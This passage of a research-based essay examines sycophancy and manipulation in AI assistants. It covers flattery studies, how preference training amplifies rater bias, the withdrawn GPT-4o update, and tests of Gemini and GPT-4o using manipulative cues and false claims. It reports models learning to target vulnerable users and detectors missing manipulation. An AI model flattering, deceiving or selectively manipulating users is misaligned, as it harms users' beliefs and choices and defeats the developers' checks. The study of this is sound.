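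Developers can separate warmth from agreement to some extent. Some people in Sun and Wang's experiment talked to a chatbot that praised them but kept giving both sides of the question. Thirteen participants said they liked it when a chatbot acknowledged their opinion and then gave them something else to think about. Such an answer would deserve a thumbs up, but that rating would look the same as one given for flattery.

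### When flattery backfires

Too much flattery can make people suspicious. Sun and Wang asked 224 Americans to discuss driverless cars with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot either sided with the participant's opinion or consistently gave arguments for and against, and either praised the participant or kept a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7.

| | Sided with the participant | Gave both sides |
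|---|---|---|
| Praised the participant | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the chatbot seem less authentic when it was full of praise, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. Statistical analysis suggests that people trusted the chatbot more when it seemed more authentic. Of those who got both praise and agreement, 26 said they were sceptical, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously.

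These results do not establish that sycophancy lowers trust in friendly chatbots. Praise also made the chatbot seem more sociable and agreement made people less irritated, and both effects were associated with more trust. The effect on authenticity was small and only just significant (p = 0.033). Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbot 4.97 for how complimentary it was and the neutral one 4.81.

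The chatbot that seemed most authentic took the user's side in a neutral tone. Of the people who used it, 72.9% kept or strengthened their original opinion, compared with 57.1% of those who heard both sides in the same tone. If this result holds up, a developer who removed only the gushing compliments might end up with a model that is just as sycophantic but that users trust more.

The interviews by Shi and colleagues provide more evidence that people dislike manipulation when they notice it. Of 34 people, 31 noticed that a chatbot had slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep, and only one of them still preferred its reply. Across all 11 tactics, people who recognised the manipulation chose the manipulative reply in 57 of 310 cases (18.4%).

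Participants found flattery harder to spot and easier to forgive. Only half noticed it on their own. Shi and colleagues counted it as recognised in 25 cases, apparently including some where the interviewer had explained the tactic. In eight of those cases, people still preferred the flattering reply. One participant called flattery manipulation, "just not in a bad way".

The participants were young people who regularly used chatbots, and they judged replies to somebody else's question. Before asking which reply they preferred, the interviewer asked whether either felt manipulative, which would put people on their guard. In ordinary use, people rarely get this warning or see a better answer next to the one they received.

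### Momentary and reflective preferences

The evidence makes more sense if we separate what people choose in the moment from what they endorse when they know more. When asked in general terms what they want from AI, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value, according to an international survey by Coelho and Hale that Naveed and Fain cite. In a survey of 228 people, Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that people wanted practical advice from AI as much as from those close to them, but cared much less about getting emotional support from it. Yet the people who chose the agreeing assistant did so mostly because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

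Time alone doesn't seem to correct this. After three weeks, people using the agreeing assistant still liked it, and felt more understood by it than they had at the start. People change their minds when they find out what the assistant was doing. Shi and colleagues showed people pairs of replies, including one pair written for a user who had stopped taking medication and felt spiritually awakened. The manipulative reply was full of admiration. One participant found it heart-warming, but felt deceived once she saw the other reply, which gently recommended talking to a doctor.

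*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who used ChatGPT for their own work became demotivated when they realised that its praise had been flattery, and began to doubt whether their work was any good. Because ChatGPT would validate any position, they no longer knew which of its answers to believe. Even someone whose work was excellent loses out, because they can't learn that from the praise.

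But not everyone would reject flattery if they thought about it. Others in the same study knew that ChatGPT was validating them and were glad of it, and one credited it with improving her mental health. Some people want comfort after a bad day and have friends for criticism. They might reasonably say that researchers who call this a mistake are being paternalistic.

A good test of what people endorse would be to let them choose an assistant, tell them how the developers had instructed each one, and let them choose again. Cheng and colleagues told participants whether the model had been set up to agree or disagree, but only after collecting the ratings. Until someone runs such a test on a large and varied group, we won't know how many of the 54.6% would keep their choice.

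A developer who wants a model never to manipulate its users can't treat high ratings as evidence of success. Users will complain about product recommendations and clumsy compliments, but not about conversations that left them grateful for a false belief, so the developer has to find those conversations some other way.

Users who know that an assistant tends to flatter them, and want it to, may still not know which of its compliments they deserve. This makes them a harder case if manipulation has to be hidden, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think, because they may not seem to be manipulated when they know about the flattery in general. A writer who is happy to be flattered can still believe undeserved praise for a bad manuscript and send it to twenty publishers.

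## How training on approval teaches models to persuade

Preference training can amplify slight preferences among raters, so a model trained on ratings that favour flattery only a little may flatter nearly everyone.

### From a 60% preference to a 98% habit

Reward models, which predict raters' choices, usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Each answer has a score, called its reward, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

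P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

This is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Equivalently, the odds that A wins are e raised to the power of that lead.

Suppose raters see pairs of answers that are equally accurate and clear, but one answer in each pair flatters the user, and raters choose it 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.405.

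The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards without departing too far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which is the average reward minus β times the distance between the new model and the original. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the model can give only these two answers, call the original share of flattering answers q and the new share p. Training looks for the p that maximises

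0.405p − β[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^(0.405/β)

So training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.405/β). With a penalty strength β of 0.1, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried, this factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the original model flattered people half the time, the trained model does so about 98% of the time.

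The model moves this far because going from 50% to 98% raises the average reward by about 0.20, while the penalty is only about 0.06. The result depends heavily on how strong the penalty is and how often the original model flattered people.

| Penalty strength | Flattery after training, starting from 50% | Flattery after training, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
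| 0.1 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 97% |

If the model starts out equally likely to flatter or not, training with a penalty strength of 1 makes it flatter people exactly as often as the raters preferred flattery. Any weaker penalty exaggerates their preference.

The formula also applies when raters prefer the plain answer. If they preferred it 60% of the time, the same training (at 0.1) would cut flattery from 50% of answers to about 2%. If they preferred it 90% of the time, flattery would fall to about one answer in 3.5 billion. It would never reach zero, because multiplying the odds of a possible answer by a positive number can't make them zero. A rate that low would be close enough to zero for most purposes, but it depends on raters noticing the flattery and rejecting it nine times out of ten.

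This simplified example assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward model learns them exactly, and that training finds the best possible p, which real training only approximates. It also assumes that the answers differ only in flattery. If the plain answer is more accurate and raters can tell, accuracy may raise its reward more than flattery raises the other's, in which case training will make flattery rarer.

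The 60% could also arise if 60% of the raters always choose flattery and the other 40% never do. A reward model trained only on the pooled comparisons would still learn the same gap of 0.405, so people who never wanted flattery would also get it 98% of the time.

### How much do raters reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that, other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. The researchers took comparisons that Anthropic had used to train a helpful assistant and described each pair of answers by 23 features, including whether an answer matched those beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of pairs it hadn't seen, which made it about as accurate as a far larger reward model trained on the same data.

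Agreeing with a user is fine when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three large sets of comparisons agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. In 40% to 70% of pairs, both answers agreed with the user equally. In the rest, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two of the sets and 52% in the third. So 60% is a realistic figure for some data, but much of this agreement was with valid claims.

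The datasets differed most where users were wrong. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers. In Community Alignment, which was built to capture diverse values with annotators from five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won. So it matters a lot who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that agreeing with users who are right also carries a risk, because a reward model trained mostly on such cases may learn that agreement is good in general.

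In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions where the user leaned towards a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies to these questions, agreement became more common as the number of replies increased. On the other questions, it became rarer. Approval therefore favoured the truth in most cases, but a model that reinforces about a third of its users' misconceptions still misleads people often.

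Their mathematics also applies when there are more than two possible answers. Training makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when the agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(reward/β) than the correcting ones. If the penalty is strong, the result depends on which group has the higher average reward. If it's weak, a few exceptional replies can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 0.2, while 99 out of 100 agreeing replies score 0 and the hundredth scores 1. The agreeing replies average only 0.01, but with a penalty strength of 0.1, training still multiplies the odds of agreement by about 30. Nearly all the increase comes from that one reply, which might be an unusually eloquent defence of the user's mistake.

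Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answers. Raters tend to prefer answers that confirm their own misconceptions, and an independent rater is less likely to share the user's. Independent raters would therefore weaken the effect, but thumbs up and thumbs down in a chat app always come from the person who asked.

### Persuasion is cheaper to check than correctness

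Developers could avoid much of this by rewarding correct answers instead of popular ones. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes explained why this costs more. A company can test whether a model persuades people by paying them to chat with it and then asking what they think. She calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. Testing whether an explanation is correct requires experts in the subject. If an expert charged $200 an hour and needed an hour for each explanation (both figures are imaginary), the same money would pay for only 500,000 checks.

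Barnes noted that asking people straight after a chat isn't an ideal measure of persuasion. They may not believe what they say they believe, and they may change their minds by the following week. A company could follow up later, but the cheapest data measures only what people found convincing at the time.

The argument is weaker for mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer. Philosophy is at the other extreme, as the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on the essay. Raters can easily say whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, but there is no agreed test of whether it is correct. Hiring philosophers as raters wouldn't solve the problem, because the model could learn to write arguments that persuade philosophers. Personal questions, such as whether to leave a job, raise the same problem.

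Developers can save money by having a second language model score the answers against written criteria, but these criteria may unintentionally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used such criteria to train versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to show each of 20 values or its opposite. On average, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites.

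The difference is small, and the researchers picked these values because they were likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. But the gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000.

### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on an imperfect stand-in for correctness learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. In question-answering and programming tasks, they became more convincing without becoming more correct.

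The researchers also repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only if the model's answer was right on the first task or its program passed every test on the second. This time correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The training had rewarded right answers and ignored the explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. A company that compared the models by human approval could easily choose the less accurate one.

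A model can also win approval without saying anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) builds on Frankfurt's idea of bullshit and proposes a Bullshit Index to measure a model's indifference to the truth. The paper distinguishes four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, paltering, weasel words and unverified claims. It tests models on political questions, a set of marketplace scenarios and 2,400 new scenarios involving 100 AI assistants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the bullshit significantly worse.

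Having a model reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Perhaps reasoning helps the model find facts that suit the impression it is already giving.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users instead of paid raters, in situations that resembled everyday use. The models reliably learned extreme tactics, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

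The formula helps explain how this can happen, because the reward gap can differ from one conversation to another. Suppose some users' messages suggest that they will prefer flattery 60% of the time, and others' suggest only 40%. If the model starts out equally likely to flatter or not, the training in the earlier example would lead it to flatter the first group 98% of the time and the second group 2% of the time. This can happen without the model planning to exploit anyone, as long as the conversation contains some clue about what the user will reward.

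This makes it very hard to verify that a model never manipulates users. If a model manipulates only vulnerable users, a tester who tried it on 100 randomly chosen people would have a 13% chance of not including a single vulnerable one. A tester who did include two or three might dismiss the bad conversations as flukes, since the model behaved well in all the others.

Williams and Carroll tried two fixes: further safety training, and a second model that filtered out bad answers during training. These helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. A filter can have this effect because it removes only the manipulation it detects, and the manipulation it misses can still earn approval. The experiments don't show how often real users would reward such behaviour, since the researchers decided how the simulated users would react.

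### How much comes from earlier training?

Preference training may not be where most sycophancy starts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, each model had learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers. The table gives sycophancy scores just before and after preference training.

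| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most (11.7 points) in a later training stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers and doesn't use raters' preferences.

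These results are compatible with the formula, which describes how preference training changes whatever model it starts with. A model that already sides with the user 92% of the time can't get much worse. For all three models, the preferred answers in the training data leaned more towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example answers as comparisons, and the most sycophantic datasets all consisted of example answers.

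The study doesn't establish where the sycophancy in those examples came from. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of them, so the small models may have imitated sycophancy that the larger ones learned from raters. Yang and colleagues can't check this because the companies that build the largest models don't publish their training methods in detail. A developer who removed all flattery from the ratings could still end up with a model that had learned it earlier.

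### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, users' approval contributed both to making an OpenAI model sycophantic and to the company's decision to release it. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

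The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

As a made-up example, suppose the main signal scores plain answers 0.3 higher than flattering ones, while the thumbs ratings score flattering answers 0.4 higher. Suppose also that the model starts out equally likely to give either kind of answer, and that the penalty strength is 0.1. Trained on the main signal alone, the model flatters people about 5% of the time. If the developer averages the two signals, flattering answers score 0.05 higher than plain ones, and the model flatters people about 62% of the time.

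Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it generally did so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user directly before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

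OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. The few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes. The episode is still strong evidence that good ratings don't rule out flattery. OpenAI noticed the problem within days because the change was large. A slight increase in flattery, spread over several updates, would have been much harder to spot.

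OpenAI said in its first statement, which appears in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Rewarding the model for changing the user

If a model is rewarded for long-term satisfaction instead, it can also score well by changing what satisfies the user.

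Suppose a writer asks an assistant for comments on his work every week for ten weeks. At first he wants to improve, so he rates honest comments 6 out of 10 and flattery 5. But after three weeks of flattery he gets used to praise and starts rating it 9. Ten weeks of honest comments would total 60 points, and ten weeks of flattery would total 3 × 5 + 7 × 9 = 78. Training on total satisfaction therefore favours flattery, even though the writer preferred honest comments at the start and ten weeks of flattery would total only 50 by his original ratings.

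*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides a mathematical framework for cases like this. The standard framework, a Markov decision process, describes a system that acts, moves from one situation to another and collects rewards under a fixed rule. In the paper's framework, the rule represents what a person currently wants, which the system's actions can change. The same flattering comment can therefore score 5 by what the writer wanted originally and 9 by what he wants now, and the developer has to decide which score should count.

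The paper compares eight natural objectives for a system in this position and finds that each may fail to prevent unwanted influence or be too cautious to be practical. The writer's case helps explain why. If the developer uses the writer's preferences at the time of each comment, flattery scores higher, 78 to 60. If the developer uses the writer's final preferences for the whole period, the case for flattery is even stronger, because each of the ten weeks of flattery counts as 9.

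Using his original preferences would protect him from flattery. But it would ignore any well-reasoned change of mind, such as deciding halfway through that he'd rather write for fun. And if he had asked the assistant to help him learn to enjoy poetry, which he finds dull, every poem it showed him would rate poorly by his original preferences.

The developer could instead allow only comments that both the earlier and the later writer would prefer to no comments at all. But the earlier writer might reject the flattery, and the later one, who now expects praise, might reject the honest comments, so the assistant would have to say nothing. Almost any advice worth having could displease some version of the person it changes, so a system that strictly followed this rule would be safe but nearly useless. Byrnes found much the same problem with penalising any change in what people want.

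Ordinary preference training gives a model less incentive to change what people like, because raters judge one answer at a time and the training doesn't reward the model for what they come to like later. The incentive is stronger when a company rewards a model for how satisfied people are after weeks of use.

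## How often current models manipulate, and whether zero can be shown

Researchers test finished models for manipulation by measuring propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. Efficacy is how much the model's messages change what people believe or do. Neither measure is enough by itself, because a model with low propensity and high efficacy might be an excellent teacher or a subtle manipulator.

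### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants considered a public policy, such as a reform of farm subsidies. Others divided an imaginary sum of money between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky, or chose between two fictional food supplements.

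Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, Gemini also had instructions to use particular manipulative cues, while in the other half it had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

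The researchers looked for eight cues, drawn from the work of El-Sayed and colleagues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger
- maligning some group of outsiders
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model judged every response from the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had instructions to use cues, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the covert goal.

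The 8.8% rate is high for a model told not to deceive anyone, but Gemini had a side to argue in both kinds of conversation, so it isn't the rate for ordinary use. It is a better guide to what customers might encounter if a shop tells its assistant to push a product without saying how. The figure covers only public policy, because Akbulut and colleagues had not checked the judge on conversations about money or health.

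They came closest to ordinary use in simulated conversations, where another language model played the participant. When the tested model was told only to help the participant decide, the judge found cues in 1.9% of responses. The true rate with people may be lower, because under the other two sets of instructions, cues appeared more than twice as often in the simulations as in the real conversations (64.5% against 30.3%, and 22.3% against 8.8%).

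All these percentages depend on the judge. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples, but it matched people's labels on only 57.3% of a difficult set, made up mostly of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts who labelled a small sample of the difficult responses agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would predict (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and with laypeople slightly less than chance would predict. So the judge can detect a blatant guilt trip, but its verdicts on borderline cases are unreliable, and it isn't clear that people's verdicts are more reliable.

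### More cues, similar results

The table shows how many people switched to the side the cards or Gemini favoured, out of those who started on the other side.

| Topic | Cards | Gemini with a covert goal | Gemini told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Money | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policy and money, Gemini changed more minds than the cards, but telling it to use manipulative cues made no significant difference. For health, the instruction did make Gemini more persuasive, and without it Gemini did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues doesn't reliably predict how well it changes minds. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in Britain can't replace one in India.

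Individual cues had mixed associations with changes of mind. People were less likely to change their view in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned outsiders or cast doubt on other sources. None of the cues was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt when people resisted changing their view, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

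The study doesn't show that manipulation is ineffective. Its efficacy measure counts every change of mind, and some people presumably changed theirs because Gemini gave them a good argument. Gemini's ordinary arguments may already have persuaded most of the people who were open to changing their minds. And if bypassing someone's reasoning is wrong in itself, as the process-harm view holds, the 30.3% matters however few people the manipulation swayed.

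Participants' ratings wouldn't have exposed the manipulation. In the policy conversations, people rated Gemini 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness when it was told to use cues and 4.25 when it wasn't. In the money and health conversations, they rated it more helpful on average when it was told to use them. They did find it slightly less balanced on policy with those instructions (3.50 against 3.70 without).

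*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between detecting tactics and predicting their effect. Its benchmark, PUPPET, consists of conversations in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some, GPT-4o had a hidden goal, either harmful (getting a lonely user to rely on AI for emotional support) or beneficial (encouraging independence). Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement before and after each conversation.

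The researchers applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The scores for manipulative tactics barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. Only a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was had a significant correlation, and it was weak (0.137).

They then asked four language models to predict each person's final belief from the conversation and the starting belief. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46, which explains at most about a fifth of the variation. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was off by an average of 14 points out of 100. Shen and colleagues write in their abstract that models systematically underestimate these changes, but in their results two of the four clearly overestimated them. For now, a developer who wants to know whether a model changes people's minds has to test it on people.

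### Persuading with facts, some of them false

A model can be very persuasive without guilt trips or threats. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes a study in which 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 models. The models were told to argue for a position using one of eight strategies. Telling a model to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

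The researchers also counted the claims in each conversation that someone could check. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. This would be good news if the claims were true, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling GPT-4o (March 2025) to use facts and evidence | Its most persuasive strategy | 62% of claims accurate, against 78% with other strategies |
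| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 points more | 12.5 percentage points lower |
| Having a reward model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 points more | 2.2 percentage points lower |

In the most persuasive combinations identified, a model made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conditions.

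The false claims seem to be a by-product of the volume of claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in the research, and its *How do AI models persuade?* offers a plausible explanation: a model eventually runs out of reliable facts and starts using worse ones.

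If so, the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Training open models on successful conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. A developer could probably remove many of the false claims without making the model much less persuasive, but the model would still choose which true claims to mention.

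*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared several leading models with skilled human persuaders. The models again had instructions to use information. Participants didn't know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The human persuaders could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead |
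|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models lost their lead over the coached debaters.

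People were very bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also associated with feeling that one had learned a lot, as strongly as true claims were. This helps explain why users like persuasive answers, since an answer with many claims feels informative whether or not the claims are true.

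Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add some evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument the listener cares about. People might also use a mental shortcut and take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A model that exploited this shortcut could be manipulating people by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even if every claim were true. None of the eight cues in the DeepMind study covers this shortcut.

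When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Models that persuade without being told to

Most of the conversations so far involved a model instructed to win someone over. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), a paper with co-authors from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Chang, Ho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without such instructions. They simulated users who rejected a claim and checked whether the model's first reply argued for it.

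The model tried to persuade users of 91% of uncontroversial facts, 23% of conspiracy theories and none of the plainly harmful claims, such as that you should kidnap someone. Most of these attempts aren't necessarily manipulation, since an assistant should probably argue when a user denies an established fact.

The researchers then trained the model further on 1,014 arguments about harmless topics, leaving out any meant to deceive. Afterwards, the model argued for 59% of the conspiracy theories and 4% of the harmful claims. By contrast, adjusting the model's internal activity towards traits such as sycophancy, without retraining it, had little effect on how often it tried to persuade.

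This was one small model, so it's weak evidence about the big commercial assistants. Still, its rate for harmful claims rose from zero after training that looked innocent. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its best sales conversations is doing something quite similar.

Models may also persuade harder when a user questions them. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Walsh, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 tended to give more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. It then used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its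 rapport with the user.

According to Walsh, GPT-4 defended its suggestions even when they were wrong. GPT-4 is an old model, and the consultants had only one task, so the finding may not apply to current assistants. Still, it suggests that a test for sycophancy should check more than whether the model changes its answer, since a model can flatter someone and keep its answer in the same reply. The eight cues also don't include apologies, compliments or the use of many statistics.

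### What 10,000 clean answers would show

Sampling can easily disprove the claim that a model never manipulates, but proving it is harder. If even a few of the responses behind the 8.8% really were manipulative, the claim is false for Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal.

As an illustration, suppose a developer picks 10,000 answers at random from ordinary use and a perfect detector finds no manipulation in them. If the true rate is p, the probability of getting 10,000 clean answers is (1 − p)^10,000. This probability falls to 5% when

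p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

If a developer checks 10,000 answers and finds no manipulation, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean answers. Across 100 million conversations with one answer each, there could still be up to 30,000 cases. The true number might well be zero, but the sample can't establish that.

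| Clean answers, with no cases found | Upper bound on the rate | Possible cases in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The upper bound on the true rate shrinks as the sample grows, but it never reaches zero. Chang and colleagues tested 600 claims in six categories. If the categories were equal in size, the original model's zero for harmful claims was based on only 100 claims, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

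The bound is also much looser for a small group, such as the vulnerable 2% of users that Williams and Carroll's models learned to target. A random sample of 10,000 answers includes only about 200 to that group, so its upper bound is 1.5%. All 30,000 possible cases could involve these users. A developer can tighten this bound by sampling more answers to them, provided it knows who they are.

The result also applies only to the version the developer tested. Further training or a customer's secret instructions could change the rate of manipulation, so the developer would have to repeat the test.

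### False alarms

No real detector is perfect. Suppose, again as an illustration, that one in 1,000 answers is manipulative, which is close to the rate of severe risk of distorted beliefs in real Claude conversations. A detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 answers, we'd expect the following:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative (100) | 80 | 20 |
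| Clean (99,900) | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 80 of the 2,078 flags, or about 4%, are correct. Clean answers are so much more common that the 2% of them flagged by mistake far outnumber the manipulative answers, even though the detector isn't especially bad.

It would be hard even to tell whether this model manipulates anyone. The same detector would flag a model that never manipulates about 2,000 times, only 78 fewer than this one. An error of only 0.08 percentage points in the developer's estimate of the false-alarm rate could account for that difference.

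The DeepMind study has this problem. The judge's scores on clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the clean ones. In the simulated conversations where the model was only helping someone decide, the judge flagged 1.9% of responses, so its false-alarm rate there must have been below 5%. But nobody knows how far below, and the flagged responses could all be false alarms.

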